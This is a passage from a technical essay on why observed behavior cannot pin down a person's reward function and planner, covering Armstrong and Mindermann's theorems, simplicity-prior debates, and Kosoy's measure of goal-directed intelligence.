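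Each planner returns a single policy, so P(π|R, p) is 1 if p(R) = π and 0 otherwise. The sum is the total prior probability of the planners that turn R into π, and the observer can't calculate it without deciding how probable each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that facts alone never imply what ought to be.

### What an ignorant helper risks

Someone who wants to help the driver but doesn't know her exact reward function can't choose a plan that is guaranteed to avoid a very bad outcome. This follows from a theorem about regret, which is the expected total reward of the best plan minus that of the chosen plan.

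Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove the theorem for agents whose reward signal may be false. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum signal in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether the signal for showering or the signal for baking cakes is false. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to people by treating behavior as a signal of the reward function, distorted by the planner.

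According to the theorem, whatever plan a helper follows, some reward function makes the plan's regret at least half the largest regret possible for any plan and any reward function. The proof compares a reward function with its negative.

1. Choose the reward function R for which the best and worst plans differ most. If the best plan earns M and the worst earns m, the largest possible regret is M − m.
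2. If the helper's plan earns v under R, its regret is M − v.
3. Under −R, every total changes sign. The best plan now earns −m and the helper's plan earns −v, so the regret is v − m.
4. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m.

R and −R both fit everything the helper has seen, so the helper can't rule out either. Everitt and colleagues make the same argument with rewards between 0 and 1, pairing each R with 1 − R.

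Half the maximum regret is only a lower bound, and the potential regret grows with the number of options. Suppose a car has to choose a destination for a passenger it knows nothing about, and the rewards range from −1 to 1. With two destinations, tossing a coin limits the regret to 1, which is half the maximum of 2. With 128 destinations, any method of choosing gives at least one of them a probability of 1/128 or less. If the passenger's reward is 1 there and −1 everywhere else, the regret is at least 1.98. Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret near-maximal, which is true in this example, although the theorem guarantees only half the maximum.

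A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that applying the theorem to planners took little work, and advised them to emphasize their result on simplicity instead. The regret bound is indeed unsurprising, because behavior need not be related to reward if every planner is allowed. The usual way around such "no free lunch" theorems is to prefer simple hypotheses, but this doesn't exclude the planner that returns π for every reward function, which is one of the simplest.

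### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann construct their examples from two planners. The indifferent planner p_π returns π whatever the reward function is. The greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Any planner p also has a negative, −p, which reverses the sign of the reward function before applying p:

−p(R) = p(−R).

The negative of the greedy planner therefore takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward function R_π gives 1 for the action that π takes in a state and 0 for every other action. Each of the following pairs yields π.

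| Pair | What the planner does | Reward function | Why it takes the action π(s) in state s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Returns π for any reward | 0 everywhere | The planner ignores the reward |
| (p_g, R_π) | Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for π(s), 0 for other actions | Only π(s) has the reward 1 |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for π(s), 0 for other actions | Only π(s) has the reward −1 |

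These theorems hold for any language used to describe the pairs. For the commuter, (p_π, 0) means that she turned left and right without caring about anything. Under (p_g, R_π), every turn was the one she wanted most, including the three stray right turns. Under (−p_g, −R_π), she would have preferred the other turn every time.

None of the three pairs can represent someone who is right about some things and wrong about others. With zero reward or R_π, the commuter never makes a mistake, and with −R_π she makes one every morning. A friend who believed her reward was zero would have no reason to prefer any outcome for her. A friend who believed it was R_π would see nothing to improve, and one who believed it was −R_π would try to stop her from doing whatever she was about to do.

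### The driver's code with the labels moved

R_π can have a short description even though it specifies a number for every state and action. The driver's 73.5-bit message shows why. Suppose the 100 junctions are the whole map, so her turns make up her complete policy.

A program for R_π can contain the same message, use a route search to recover her turns from it, and assign 1 to each exit she took, so it doesn't need the 200 bits it would take to list the 100 rewarded exits. A program for p_π can recover the turns in the same way and return them as a policy. The table omits the route search, which every row uses, and the few instructions that convert one pair into another.

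| Account | Goal (bits) | Planner (bits) | Residual (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, with errors listed separately | 7 | 6.7 | 59.8 | 73.5 |
| Airport, with errors built into the planner | 7 | 66.5 | 0 | 73.5 |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 73.5 | 0 | 73.5 |
| Greedy planner, reward for every turn she takes | 73.5 | 0 | 0 | 73.5 |

The airport appears in all four programs, but in the last two it only helps compress a list of turns and no longer represents something she wants. The ten errors are labeled as habits in the third row and as wishes in the fourth. Changing the labels doesn't change the total, because the total depends on which instructions the message contains, not on what they stand for.

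These figures are consistent with the 200 bits that a normalized maximum likelihood code assigned to unrestricted rewards or planners. That code has to treat every possible record in the class alike. In a general-purpose language, a policy with some regularity can have a short program, and the degenerate pairs reuse that program.

### The proof for general-purpose languages

To turn this observation into a theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations:

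1. f₁(p) = (p, 0) attaches the zero reward to a planner.
2. f₂(R) = (p_g, R) attaches the greedy planner to a reward function.
3. f₃(p, R) = p(R) runs a planner on a reward function to get a policy.
4. f₄(p, R) = (−p, −R) negates both members of a pair.
5. f₅(π) = p_π builds the planner that always returns π.
6. f₆(π) = R_π builds the reward function that rewards whatever π does.

f₃ recovers the policy from any compatible pair. Applying f₅ and then f₁ to the policy gives (p_π, 0), while applying f₆ and then f₂ gives (p_g, R_π). Applying f₄ to that second pair gives (−p_g, −R_π). The proof uses these three conversions and f₄ on its own. A programming language is c-reasonable if none of these four ever lengthens the shortest program for a pair by more than c bits.

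Proposition 7 states that in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair. To prove it, let (p, R) be the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is, with length K_min. The first conversion turns it into (p_π, 0), so

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K_min + c.

The other two conversions give the same bound for (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π), which completes the proof. Even if the simplest pair is the intended one, it contains all the information needed to build the degenerate pairs.

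The proposition is a theorem about c-reasonable languages, but it doesn't limit the size of c. Every general-purpose language has some finite c, because each conversion is a fixed program that one can add to the program for any pair. In a language contrived to favor the intended pair, c can be so large that the proposition, though still true, is almost uninformative. Armstrong and Mindermann judge that c is small in ordinary languages because the operations are simple. The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop that compares each action's reward with the best found so far.

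A reviewer of an earlier draft asked Armstrong and Mindermann for an upper bound on a similar constant, because the number of pairs that count as "simplest" can grow exponentially with it. Writing the four conversions in Python gives a rough idea of the constant's size. Once a program has defined p and R, each conversion takes at most three short lines. The longest is about 80 characters, or 640 bits at 8 bits per character.

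A difference of 640 bits is very small compared with the length of any realistic program for everything a person would do, but it matters as evidence, because the shorter pair starts out 2⁶⁴⁰ times as probable. Proposition 7 alone would allow the intended pair to be shorter than the degenerate ones by that much. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones, but this is a conjecture.

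### The opposite goal

The operation f₄ also applies to the intended pair. If p(R) = π, then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π,

so the negated pair is compatible with the same policy. In a c-reasonable language, negation adds at most c bits to any pair. Negating twice restores the original, so undoing a negation also adds at most c bits, and the two lengths therefore satisfy

|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c.

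This is Proposition 8. The negated pair is provably compatible in any language, but the claim that the two lengths are close again depends on c being small.

In the negated pair, the driver wants to stay away from the airport, but her planner takes her toward whatever she most wants to avoid, with ten exceptions. If the code includes one bit for the sign of the reward function and one for the sign of the planner, the original and negated pairs both take 75.5 bits. Ordinary programming languages also give neither pair a much shorter description. In Python, a greedy planner uses "max" and its negative can use "min", which is just as long.

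A helper who acts on the wrong one of these accounts does as much harm as possible, because the plan that earns the most under −R earns the least under R. If the driver does want to reach the airport, a navigation system that maximizes −R will find the most effective way to keep her from getting there.

An exact tie between R and −R leaves even a helper who weighs both with no reason to choose one plan over another. Each reward has a probability of one-half, and a plan that earns v under R earns −v under −R, so every plan has an expected reward of zero. If R is three bits shorter, it is eight times as probable, so a plan that earns v under R has an expected reward of 7v/9, and the helper chooses the plan that is best for R. If −R is three bits shorter instead, which a different programming language could easily cause, the helper chooses the plan that is worst for R.

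### Limiting one part or balancing both

Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner doesn't exclude every degenerate pair. A limit on the reward function can rule out R_π, which contains the driver's entire policy, but it always allows (p_π, 0), whose reward function is the simplest possible. A limit on the planner still allows (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π), because their planners are very simple.

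One could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann counter that one can divide the states into two groups by a simple rule and use a different degenerate pair for each group.

Suppose the driver's junctions are numbered and five of her errors occur at even-numbered ones. At even-numbered junctions, the planner returns the exit she takes regardless of the reward, and the reward is zero. At odd-numbered junctions, the planner is greedy, and the reward is 1 for the exit she takes. The planner and the reward function are perfectly balanced, since each takes 41.6 bits to describe separately. Describing them together takes 76.2 bits because the joint description specifies the airport only once. That is 2.7 bits longer than the original message, not counting the rule that divides the junctions.

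The account that treats the airport as the goal and assigns the errors to the planner has 7 bits in the reward function and 66.5 in the planner. Requiring balance would therefore reject this sensible account and keep the artificial one. Other dividing rules can produce any other proportion an observer requires. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that a divided pair may not be the simplest one with the required balance, but they see no reason to expect a reasonable pair to be simpler. They add that most proposals of this kind come from a wish to escape the theorem rather than from a principled understanding of planners and rewards.

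Counting running time does not remove the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that add the lengths of the programs for p and R to the time needed to run the planner on the reward function, or to the logarithm of that time. The indifferent planner ignores the reward, so (p_π, 0) runs about as fast as π itself and remains among the simplest pairs. The greedy planner is slower with R_π because it runs π again to check the reward of each action. With four exits this takes about four times as long, which adds 2 bits to the logarithmic measure but can add a great deal to the other. To avoid the extra work, Armstrong and Mindermann let planners read the reward function's source code. A modified greedy planner can then recognize code that merely rewards what π does and run π once. Their Proposition 10 states that under this assumption the result holds for both measures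 and all three pairs, although they only sketch the proof.

### Why observing more environments is not enough

Researchers knew long before this result that behavior doesn't determine a unique reward function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two causes. One, representational unidentifiability, comes from the way rewards are written down. Adding the same number to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, doesn't change the preferences they represent. Observation also can't rule out a constant reward function, because it makes every policy optimal.

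Experimental unidentifiability arises when different goals would lead an agent to behave the same way in a given environment. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a place x. It may care only about x, or it may also value another place y a little and pass through y whenever this causes no delay. Moving the walls can reveal which is true. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then it places some value on y.

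Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can arrange any connections between states needs few such tests. The agent first chooses between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, until the experimenter knows the best and worst states. Then, in each remaining state, it chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. By adjusting the odds of the gamble each time, the experimenter halves the remaining uncertainty about each state's reward. Because one environment can test many states at once, 24 environments are enough to measure the rewards of 100 states to within about a thousandth of the full range.

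A single environment reveals much less. Amin and Singh simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried many combinations of one maze and one setting of a standard inference method. Even with the best combination, the estimated reward for at least one square was typically wrong by more than 5.

More recent work on inverse reinforcement learning describes a similar ambiguity for agents that choose noisily. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that expert behavior in a single environment determines the reward function only up to potential-based shaping. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple example in which each action's reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. If the driver takes the best exit with probability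 0.9 and each of the three others with probability 1/30, the reward is −0.11 for the best exit and −3.40 for each of the others. With these rewards, a Boltzmann-rational planner reproduces her behavior exactly, whatever her real reward function is.

This logarithmic reward resembles R_π because it turns the behavior itself into a goal. But here the observer already knows the planner, so experiments can help distinguish the logarithmic reward from the true one. The two may imply different behavior after a road closes, which is why *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests observing people in changed environments.

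Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind of unidentifiability, which arises when the agent may be irrational in unknown ways. Amin and Singh's tests depend on the agent always choosing optimally. If the planner is unknown, an agent that goes to y may value y, or it may have a planner that leads it to places it dislikes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes that methods based only on behavior need strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative when observation cannot supply them.

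An observer can still rule out some degenerate pairs by requiring the reward function to stay the same when the environment changes. Suppose that the driver normally turns left at a junction, so R_π gives 1 for turning left there. If the road is closed some way past the left exit and she turns right, the greedy planner with the old R_π wrongly predicts a left turn. This test rules out nothing in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, where a state is a full description of the situation. The junction with the road closed is a different state from the junction with the road open, and R_π can reward a different exit in each.

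The other pairs still fit the behavior even if the reward function has to stay the same. The indifferent planner can return one policy for the open road and another for the closed one, with a reward of zero in both cases. The negated version of the intended pair predicts the same turn as the intended pair on every map, so no experiment can distinguish the two.

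## Whether the intended pair could still be the simplest

Proposition 7 shows that the three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair, but it doesn't identify the shortest pair, which could still be the intended one. In that case, an observer who chose the shortest pair would find the right goal. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is unlikely. They conjecture that the intended pair is much longer than the shortest one, and they support this with informal arguments.

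### Why the intended pair might be longer

Armstrong and Mindermann give three grounds for their conjecture. First, a reasonable account of a person has to include many biases, such as anchoring, and their strengths, while the degenerate pairs include none of these. Second, human judgments about rationality are contingent. People often agree about who is acting foolishly, but a short formula might not reproduce their verdicts. In a later discussion, Armstrong adds that our understanding of other minds makes it feel easy to separate preferences from mistakes, although that understanding is very hard to write as a program. Third, researchers have long looked for a simple method of separating the two without finding one.

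*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an earlier version of the paper, has a theorem in place of the conjecture. Its proof uses a function B that measures how much immediate reward the person gives up in each state:

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max R(s, a), over all actions a.

B is 0 in every state for the indifferent planner with zero reward and for the greedy planner with R_π, and −1 in every state for the negated greedy pair. For the intended pair, B presumably varies in a complicated way, because people make mistakes and accept small losses now for larger gains later. A short program can calculate both π and B from the intended pair, so describing the pair can't take many fewer bits than describing π and B together. The theorem assumes that describing π and B together takes over 5C bits more than describing π alone, where C is a constant similar to c. The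 intended pair therefore has a longer description than all three degenerate pairs.

The theorem depends almost entirely on this assumption. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference where the final paper appeared, called it strong and unjustified, and thought the coefficient of 5 looked contrived to make the proof work. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer found their explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. The earlier version acknowledges that a simple way to get from π to B would undermine the theorem.

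### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed the donor example, argues that these grounds don't support the conjecture. He considers what he calls the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, that the shortest program for the policy is the intended planner applied to the intended reward function. If this hypothesis is true, a program for R_π contains the intended pair plus a few further instructions, because it has to contain the policy. An observer who tried pairs in order of length would then reach the intended pair before any degenerate one. This is consistent with Proposition 7.

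The detail of human bias shows only that the intended pair is long. Human behavior is complicated, so every program that generates it is long, but the conjecture requires some other program to be shorter than the intended pair. We also can't infer much about length from the failure to find a simple method. Physicists haven't found a complete set of laws either, and they don't search possible theories from shortest to longest.

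Kokotajlo also discusses the argument that the intended pair must be more complex than the policy because it answers questions the policy leaves open, such as which of the driver's turns were mistakes. He replies that every program for a policy contains information beyond the policy, because many programs generate the same one. The length of the shortest program still equals the policy's complexity. Similarly, the phrase "20 digits of 9" is shorter than the number it describes, even though it contains extra information, such as how to spell "digits".

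His broadest objection is that the same argument would count against physics. Physicists explain the events E in the universe by applying laws L to initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This has the same form as p(R) = π and also has degenerate versions. The initial conditions could be empty while the laws list every event, or they could contain every event while the laws do nothing. Either version can use the true laws and conditions to generate its list, so neither is more than slightly longer than the true pair. Few philosophers of science would conclude that simplicity can't help us find the laws of nature.

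### What the policy leaves out

Armstrong's main answer is that facts about bias are extra information. He compares two fully compressed files. The first unpacks into a picture, which represents the policy. The second unpacks into the same picture plus another complicated one, which represents the facts about bias. If the two pictures are at least partly independent, the second file must be larger. Kokotajlo objects that this assumes its conclusion, since under his hypothesis the second file need not be larger. Armstrong accepts that the facts about bias might follow from the policy in some simple way, but counts the failure to find such a way as evidence that they don't.

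A standard identity in algorithmic information theory shows exactly where they disagree. A short program recovers π from any compatible pair, so up to a constant

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*),

where π* is the shortest program for the policy. The last term is the number of bits needed to get from that program to the intended pair. Kokotajlo's hypothesis makes it a small constant, while Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture makes it large. In Armstrong's comparison, a photograph and its mirror image compress to hardly more than one photograph, but two unrelated photographs take about twice as much.

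Either the intended pair or a degenerate pair can be the simplest. Suppose that blue signs mark the quickest exit to the airport at all 100 junctions, and that the driver makes no errors. The rule "take the exit with the blue sign" then generates all her turns. Suppose this rule takes 40 bits, and converting a program for a policy into a degenerate pair takes 10 more. In the intended pair, her goal is to reach the airport, and her planner would find a route to any of the other 127 destinations if that were her goal instead. No signs lead to those destinations, so the planner needs a route search of 3,000 bits. The table compares a language without a route search to one that has it built in.

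| Language | Intended pair (bits) | Shortest degenerate pair (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Without a route search | 3,007 | 50 |
| With a built-in route search | 7 | 17 |

In the first language, the intended pair is 2,957 bits longer because its planner also determines what she would do with goals she doesn't have. In the second, Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, and the shortest way to describe the degenerate pairs is to describe the intended pair and add 10 bits. The degenerate pairs are within 10 bits of the minimum in both languages, as Proposition 7 requires.

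Armstrong's remark about understanding other minds applies to this example. A language with a humanlike theory of mind built in might make the intended pair short, as the route search does here. But someone would have to write that theory of mind first, and could not derive it from the record of behavior alone.

*Preferences and biases, the information argument* restates Armstrong's view in general terms: a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's full policy. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, illustrates it with an auction for chocolate. The bidder shows anchoring toward a number that the announcer has just mentioned, which could again be either a bias or a taste. The bidder also offers more for milk chocolate, which the announcer calls "sweet", than for dark chocolate, which the announcer calls "sour".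 There are three possible explanations for this:

1. The bidder prefers milk chocolate.
2. The bidder prefers dark chocolate, but the words distort the bids.
3. The bidder prefers dark chocolate, but the words change how enjoyable each kind is.

Combining these with the two explanations of the announced number gives six pairs with identical bids.

Picking one of six takes 2.6 bits if the code treats them all alike, but a code can make some shorter than others. One of the six may be part of the shortest program for the bids, and picking it would then take almost no extra bits. The auction therefore shows that a policy doesn't determine a pair, which Kokotajlo accepts, but it doesn't show that the intended pair is longer. A large difference in length requires many independent choices like this one. A hundred of them would take about 258 bits, but if one short rule settled them all, the observer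 would need only the bits for that rule.

Armstrong also considers letting the bidder choose the number that the announcer mentions. A bidder who enjoys naming nearby numbers would choose a low one, to get that enjoyment from a cheap bid. A bidder who knows about the bias would choose the number they would have bid anyway. To explain the second choice as fully rational, an observer must add another taste to the reward function. Armstrong argues that this looks contrived only because we already assume that people want money and don't care about random numbers. He adds that full rationality will always be the simpler explanation, but Proposition 7 guarantees only that the fully rational account stays within c bits of the shortest one, however many experiments the policy covers.

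### Whether physics is a fair comparison

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, agrees that simplicity is enough for predicting behavior, just as it is for predicting events in physics. The division into two parts matters for counterfactual questions, and he doubts that even in physics the shortest pair of laws and initial conditions would answer those correctly. If it did, he would attribute this to physics really working by simple rules that stay the same whatever the initial state. He would be astonished if a reward function in people's heads drove their behavior in the same way.

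Armstrong compares predicting the world to working out a person's policy, and treats dividing the policy as a separate step. With unlimited data and reasoning power, physicists could finish their task, but an observer of people would still have to decide what counts as a preference.

Kokotajlo replies that physicists also need to separate laws from initial conditions, since they may ask what would have happened if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. In the degenerate pair with empty initial conditions, the laws already list every event, so changing the conditions changes nothing and posting the codes appears harmless. Another participant suggests avoiding this division by adding a video of the codes going online to all the data so far and having a program predict what comes next.

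Another participant pointed out a further difference, which seems more important. A physical law turns each state of the world into the next, so history contains countless examples of the same law working on different inputs. This repetition is a reason to expect that the shortest program for events contains the true law, even though the degenerate laws still exist. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the observer sees a planner work on only one reward function, so there is no comparable reason to expect that the shortest program for the policy contains the person's goal.

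### Odds between pairs that predict the same behavior

Under a prior of 2^(−length), a difference of 10 bits means odds of 1,024 to 1, so pairs "within a constant" of each other can have very different probabilities. The table compares the intended pair with its negation and the three degenerate pairs, assuming that these four rivals all have the same length.

| Length of the intended pair | Odds in its favor against one rival | Its probability among the five |
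|---|---|---|
| 10 bits shorter | 1,024 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 3 bits shorter | 8 to 1 | 67% |
| Equal | 1 to 1 | 20% |
| 3 bits longer | 1 to 8 | 3% |
| 10 bits longer | 1 to 1,024 | 0.02% |

Armstrong argues that simplicity can't distinguish the intended pair from its negation because their complexities are comparable. That is too strong if the two minus signs take only 10 bits. Kokotajlo points out that any theory has a twisted version in which two changes cancel out, so if such versions made Occam's razor fail here, it would fail for every theory. However, the number of bits the minus signs take depends on the language, and in some languages the negated pair is shorter.

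Shah argues that if N decompositions have about the same complexity as the correct one, the chance that the correct one is also the simplest is roughly 1/N. Kokotajlo replies that similar complexity is not equal complexity, and that a search for the simplest theory won't select a twisted version, because describing it means describing the original and then adding the twist.

The calculation supports Kokotajlo's argument if all the rivals are variations on the intended pair. A thousand variations, each 10 bits longer, together have 1,000/1,024 of the intended pair's weight, which leaves the intended pair with a probability of about 51 percent. If each rival adds a single codeword from one prefix code, the Kraft inequality ensures that their combined weight never exceeds the intended pair's. Shah's argument is stronger when the rivals are unrelated to the intended pair. If a thousand unrelated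 programs of similar length generate the policy, the reasonable one will be the shortest only by luck.

Two pairs with the same policy give every action the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged. If an observer starts with a 50-bit advantage for the wrong pair, watching more behavior can't correct it. More behavior does help when the pairs predict different actions. For example, about 122 junctions are enough to overcome a 50-bit advantage for the harbor when the driver is really heading for the airport. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that predicts data by weighting programs according to their length, also depends on the choice of language. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that this choice changes the bound on its prediction errors only by a constant, and that the method eventually succeeds even with a terrible choice.

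Even for prediction, eventual success is only a partial defense. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) considers two common objections to Solomonoff prediction, that it depends on the choice of language and that no computer can carry it out. Defenders answer the first with long-run convergence and the second with computable approximations. The two answers are incompatible, because no computable approximation converges in the same way. Convergence doesn't help an observer choose between pairs with the same policy at all, because those pairs predict the same behavior.

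*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why odds that no evidence can change matter more for preferences than for physics. Suppose someone proposes that tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence can change the odds between this theory and ordinary general relativity, but a physicist can make the same predictions with either. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict the same behavior, yet a machine that maximizes one may act very differently from a machine that maximizes the other. A commenter gives the example of someone who drinks coffee but would prefer not to need it. A helper could treat the coffee drinking as a mistake. With another model of irrationality, the helper could conclude that the person really wants heroin and avoids it by mistake, since someone who tried it would probably want more.

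The contrast with physics isn't absolute. A reader of the angel example pointed out that an agent that cared about angels might act differently depending on which theory it believed.

### Excluding the known degenerate pairs

Armstrong isn't too worried about the three degenerate pairs, because two bits of information would rule them out. He expects other, almost equally degenerate pairs to take their place. One example is a nearly rational bidder whose only bias is to name prices far from the number just mentioned. Armstrong argues that an observer who has excluded all such pairs has in effect defined the intended pair by hand.

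The strength of this argument depends on the conjecture. If the intended pair is 50 bits above the minimum, there could be around 2⁵⁰ shorter compatible pairs, or about a thousand trillion, which is too many to exclude one by one. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, no compatible pair is shorter than the intended one, so the observer doesn't have to exclude any.

Kokotajlo's reply refutes the step from "the intended pair is complex" to "the intended pair is more complex than its rivals", and the similar step from "it contains more information". It doesn't affect the theorem that behavior rules out no reward function, or the propositions on degenerate and negated pairs. It also doesn't give a reason to believe the sufficiency hypothesis, which Kokotajlo suspects is false.

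One of his doubts concerns strange programs that happen to be short. A universe with simple laws might contain beings who simulate ours and write out someone's policy in giant flaming letters. The shortest program for the policy might then be to run that universe until the letters appear and copy them. Kokotajlo suggests that a prior that also penalizes running time might avoid this, but Shah doesn't feel much better about such a prior.

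Kokotajlo also expects that a better science of the mind will explain behavior with new concepts, and that the simplest explanation will have many components that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to decide which components a helper should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on. He thinks this question may be intractable, because it depends partly on philosophical questions about what rationality is.

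## Requiring the goal to be much shorter than the behavior

The shortest planner–reward pair can be degenerate because a program for the policy can serve as the goal almost unchanged. An observer could try to prevent this by accepting a goal only if it is far shorter than the policy it explains. A reward function that copies all the driver's turns is about as long as her policy and would fail this test, while "reach the airport" might pass. However, it is hard to define a policy's length in a way that allows a goal to be much shorter than the policy.

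### Short goals and long tables

Michele Campolo, who studies what makes an agent goal-directed, uses the example of a maze. Suppose an agent can choose among four moves on each square. A table that lists one move per square takes 2 bits per square, or 200 bits for a maze of 100 squares and 20,000 bits for one of 10,000. Most such tables have no shorter description.

The policy of an agent trained to leave the maze does have one. Its reward is 1 at the exit and the same small negative number on every other square. A procedure p assigns these rewards by finding the exit on the map D, and a training algorithm of fixed length c turns them into a policy. Therefore

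K(π | D) ≤ K(p | D) + c.

If p takes 100 bits and the training algorithm takes 3,000, the description takes 3,100 bits for a maze of any size. This is shorter than a list of the moves only in mazes of more than 1,550 squares.

Since every policy is optimal for some reward function, Campolo compares the length of the reward function with the size of the environment. A reward function that gives each square a different number with no pattern gets longer as the maze grows, just as the table does.

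A short goal can also carry over to new situations. Rohin Shah compares two tic-tac-toe programs that make identical moves. One searches through the possible continuations, and the other looks up its moves in a table. If the winning conditions change, the searching program can still win, but the table is useless. Campolo adds that when a whole policy is generated from a short goal, a small mistake in the goal can change the policy everywhere. For example, an agent whose reward is at the entrance instead of the exit would go the wrong way in every maze.

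### Short descriptions without a goal

Shah agrees that a short description is one aspect of being goal-directed but doesn't think it is sufficient. A policy of always taking action A is extremely simple, yet he wouldn't call it goal-directed. In the driver's code, "always take the left exit" is 2 bits long, shorter than the 7 bits that name the airport.

Campolo agrees about this policy, mainly because it does nothing to keep action A available. A driver who really wanted to turn left would avoid roads where the left exit might be closed. Another participant suggests that the goal is too local, because it concerns only the agent's own output. Campolo finds locality a useful distinction but doubts that every goal has to be about the outside world.

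Description length does not measure robustness or locality, but a length test can still exclude Shah's example if it requires the goal to be much shorter than the policy. The policy in that example is only 2 bits long, so no goal can be much shorter.

### Why plain complexity leaves no gap

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, began with this requirement and found an obstacle. Let U be a utility function, which scores whole histories of actions and observations, and let ζ be a prior, which gives the probability of each observation after each action. "The best policy for U under ζ" is then a complete description of a policy, so

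K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + c,

where c is the length of the instructions for finding the best policy. However elaborate the behavior looks, its shortest program exceeds the goal and the prior by at most a constant.

In the maze, the table grows without limit, but the shortest program for the exit-finding policy never takes more than 3,100 bits, 3,000 of which are the training algorithm. In a language with that algorithm built in, the policy and the goal would be almost the same length. Chess has the same problem, because a short program that searches the entire game tree would play perfectly given enough time.

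Kosoy first concluded that a useful definition had to count computing time as well as length. She later withdrew this because the best policy under the Solomonoff prior ζ₀ has no program. This prior is an uncomputable mixture of all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, maximizes expected utility under this prior and is also uncomputable. Computable policies can only approximate AIXI, so a policy can be longer than its goal by any amount.

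### Kosoy's definition

In Kosoy's definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if some prior ζ and utility function U satisfy the following condition for every policy π′:

if π′ has at least as much expected utility as π, then K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

K(U) is the length of the goal. D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ζ₀ from ζ in bits, measures how unusual the agent's beliefs are. It is zero if the agent's prior is ζ₀ itself, and infinite if the agent rules out something that ζ₀ allows. Subtracting both terms from a policy's length gives g. A policy with g = 1,000 is so good at pursuing its goal that any program doing as well must be at least 1,000 bits longer than the goal and the prior together.

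The condition covers every policy that does at least as well as π, because π may be long for irrelevant reasons. If the driver's policy includes hundreds of pointless detours, a policy without them is shorter and does better, so the bits describing the detours don't raise g.

Suppose that a policy takes 10,000 bits to describe and that U gives a reward only for doing exactly what the policy does. U then takes about 10,000 bits too. The policy does as well as itself, so the condition applies to it and requires 10,000 ≥ 10,000 + g, which means g can't be much above zero. A commenter objected that a short wrapper can turn any policy into a reward function, so the overhead is minimal. Kosoy replied that a minimal overhead is still far too much, and that the overhead for an acceptable goal should be "substantially negative".

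The definition is less effective at excluding a policy copied into the prior, which Kosoy also intended it to exclude. The divergence can be small even when a belief is complicated. Take a list of 10,000 random four-way moves, which needs 20,000 bits. Suppose the prior gives 1 percent of its weight to ζ₀ and 99 percent to a world that permanently punishes any departure from the list. Every environment keeps at least a hundredth of its weight under ζ₀, so the divergence is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Yet the simple goal of avoiding punishment makes every departure from the list a loss, and any policy that does as well as the list has to contain nearly all 20,000 bits. By this calculation, a random list of moves would count as highly intelligent.

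The version in Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) closes this gap. It replaces the divergence with the length of a programming language M, which determines the prior ζ_M. The score is

g(π) = max [min K(π′) − K(U, M)],

where the minimum is over all policies that do at least as well as π, and the maximum is over all computable utility functions and all general-purpose languages. A language in which the punishing world has a very short program must itself contain the list, so K(U, M) rises by about 20,000 bits and the score falls back to about zero.

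Kosoy calls this the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. A computable policy scores at most about K(π), so "always turn left" can't score more than about 2 bits. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* interprets the score as roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. Random tables have a high K(π), but Kosoy expects them to score low, much as coin tosses have low sophistication. She conjectures that policies generated at random by a program score, on average, no higher than about the program's length.

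Changing the language used to measure K changes the score by at most a constant. Kosoy contrasts this with Shane Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, which is a policy's expected performance under the Solomonoff prior. For some languages, the policy that scores highest on that measure always takes the same action, because the prior assigns high probability to environments where any other action leads to an inescapable hell.

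### Agents with short programs

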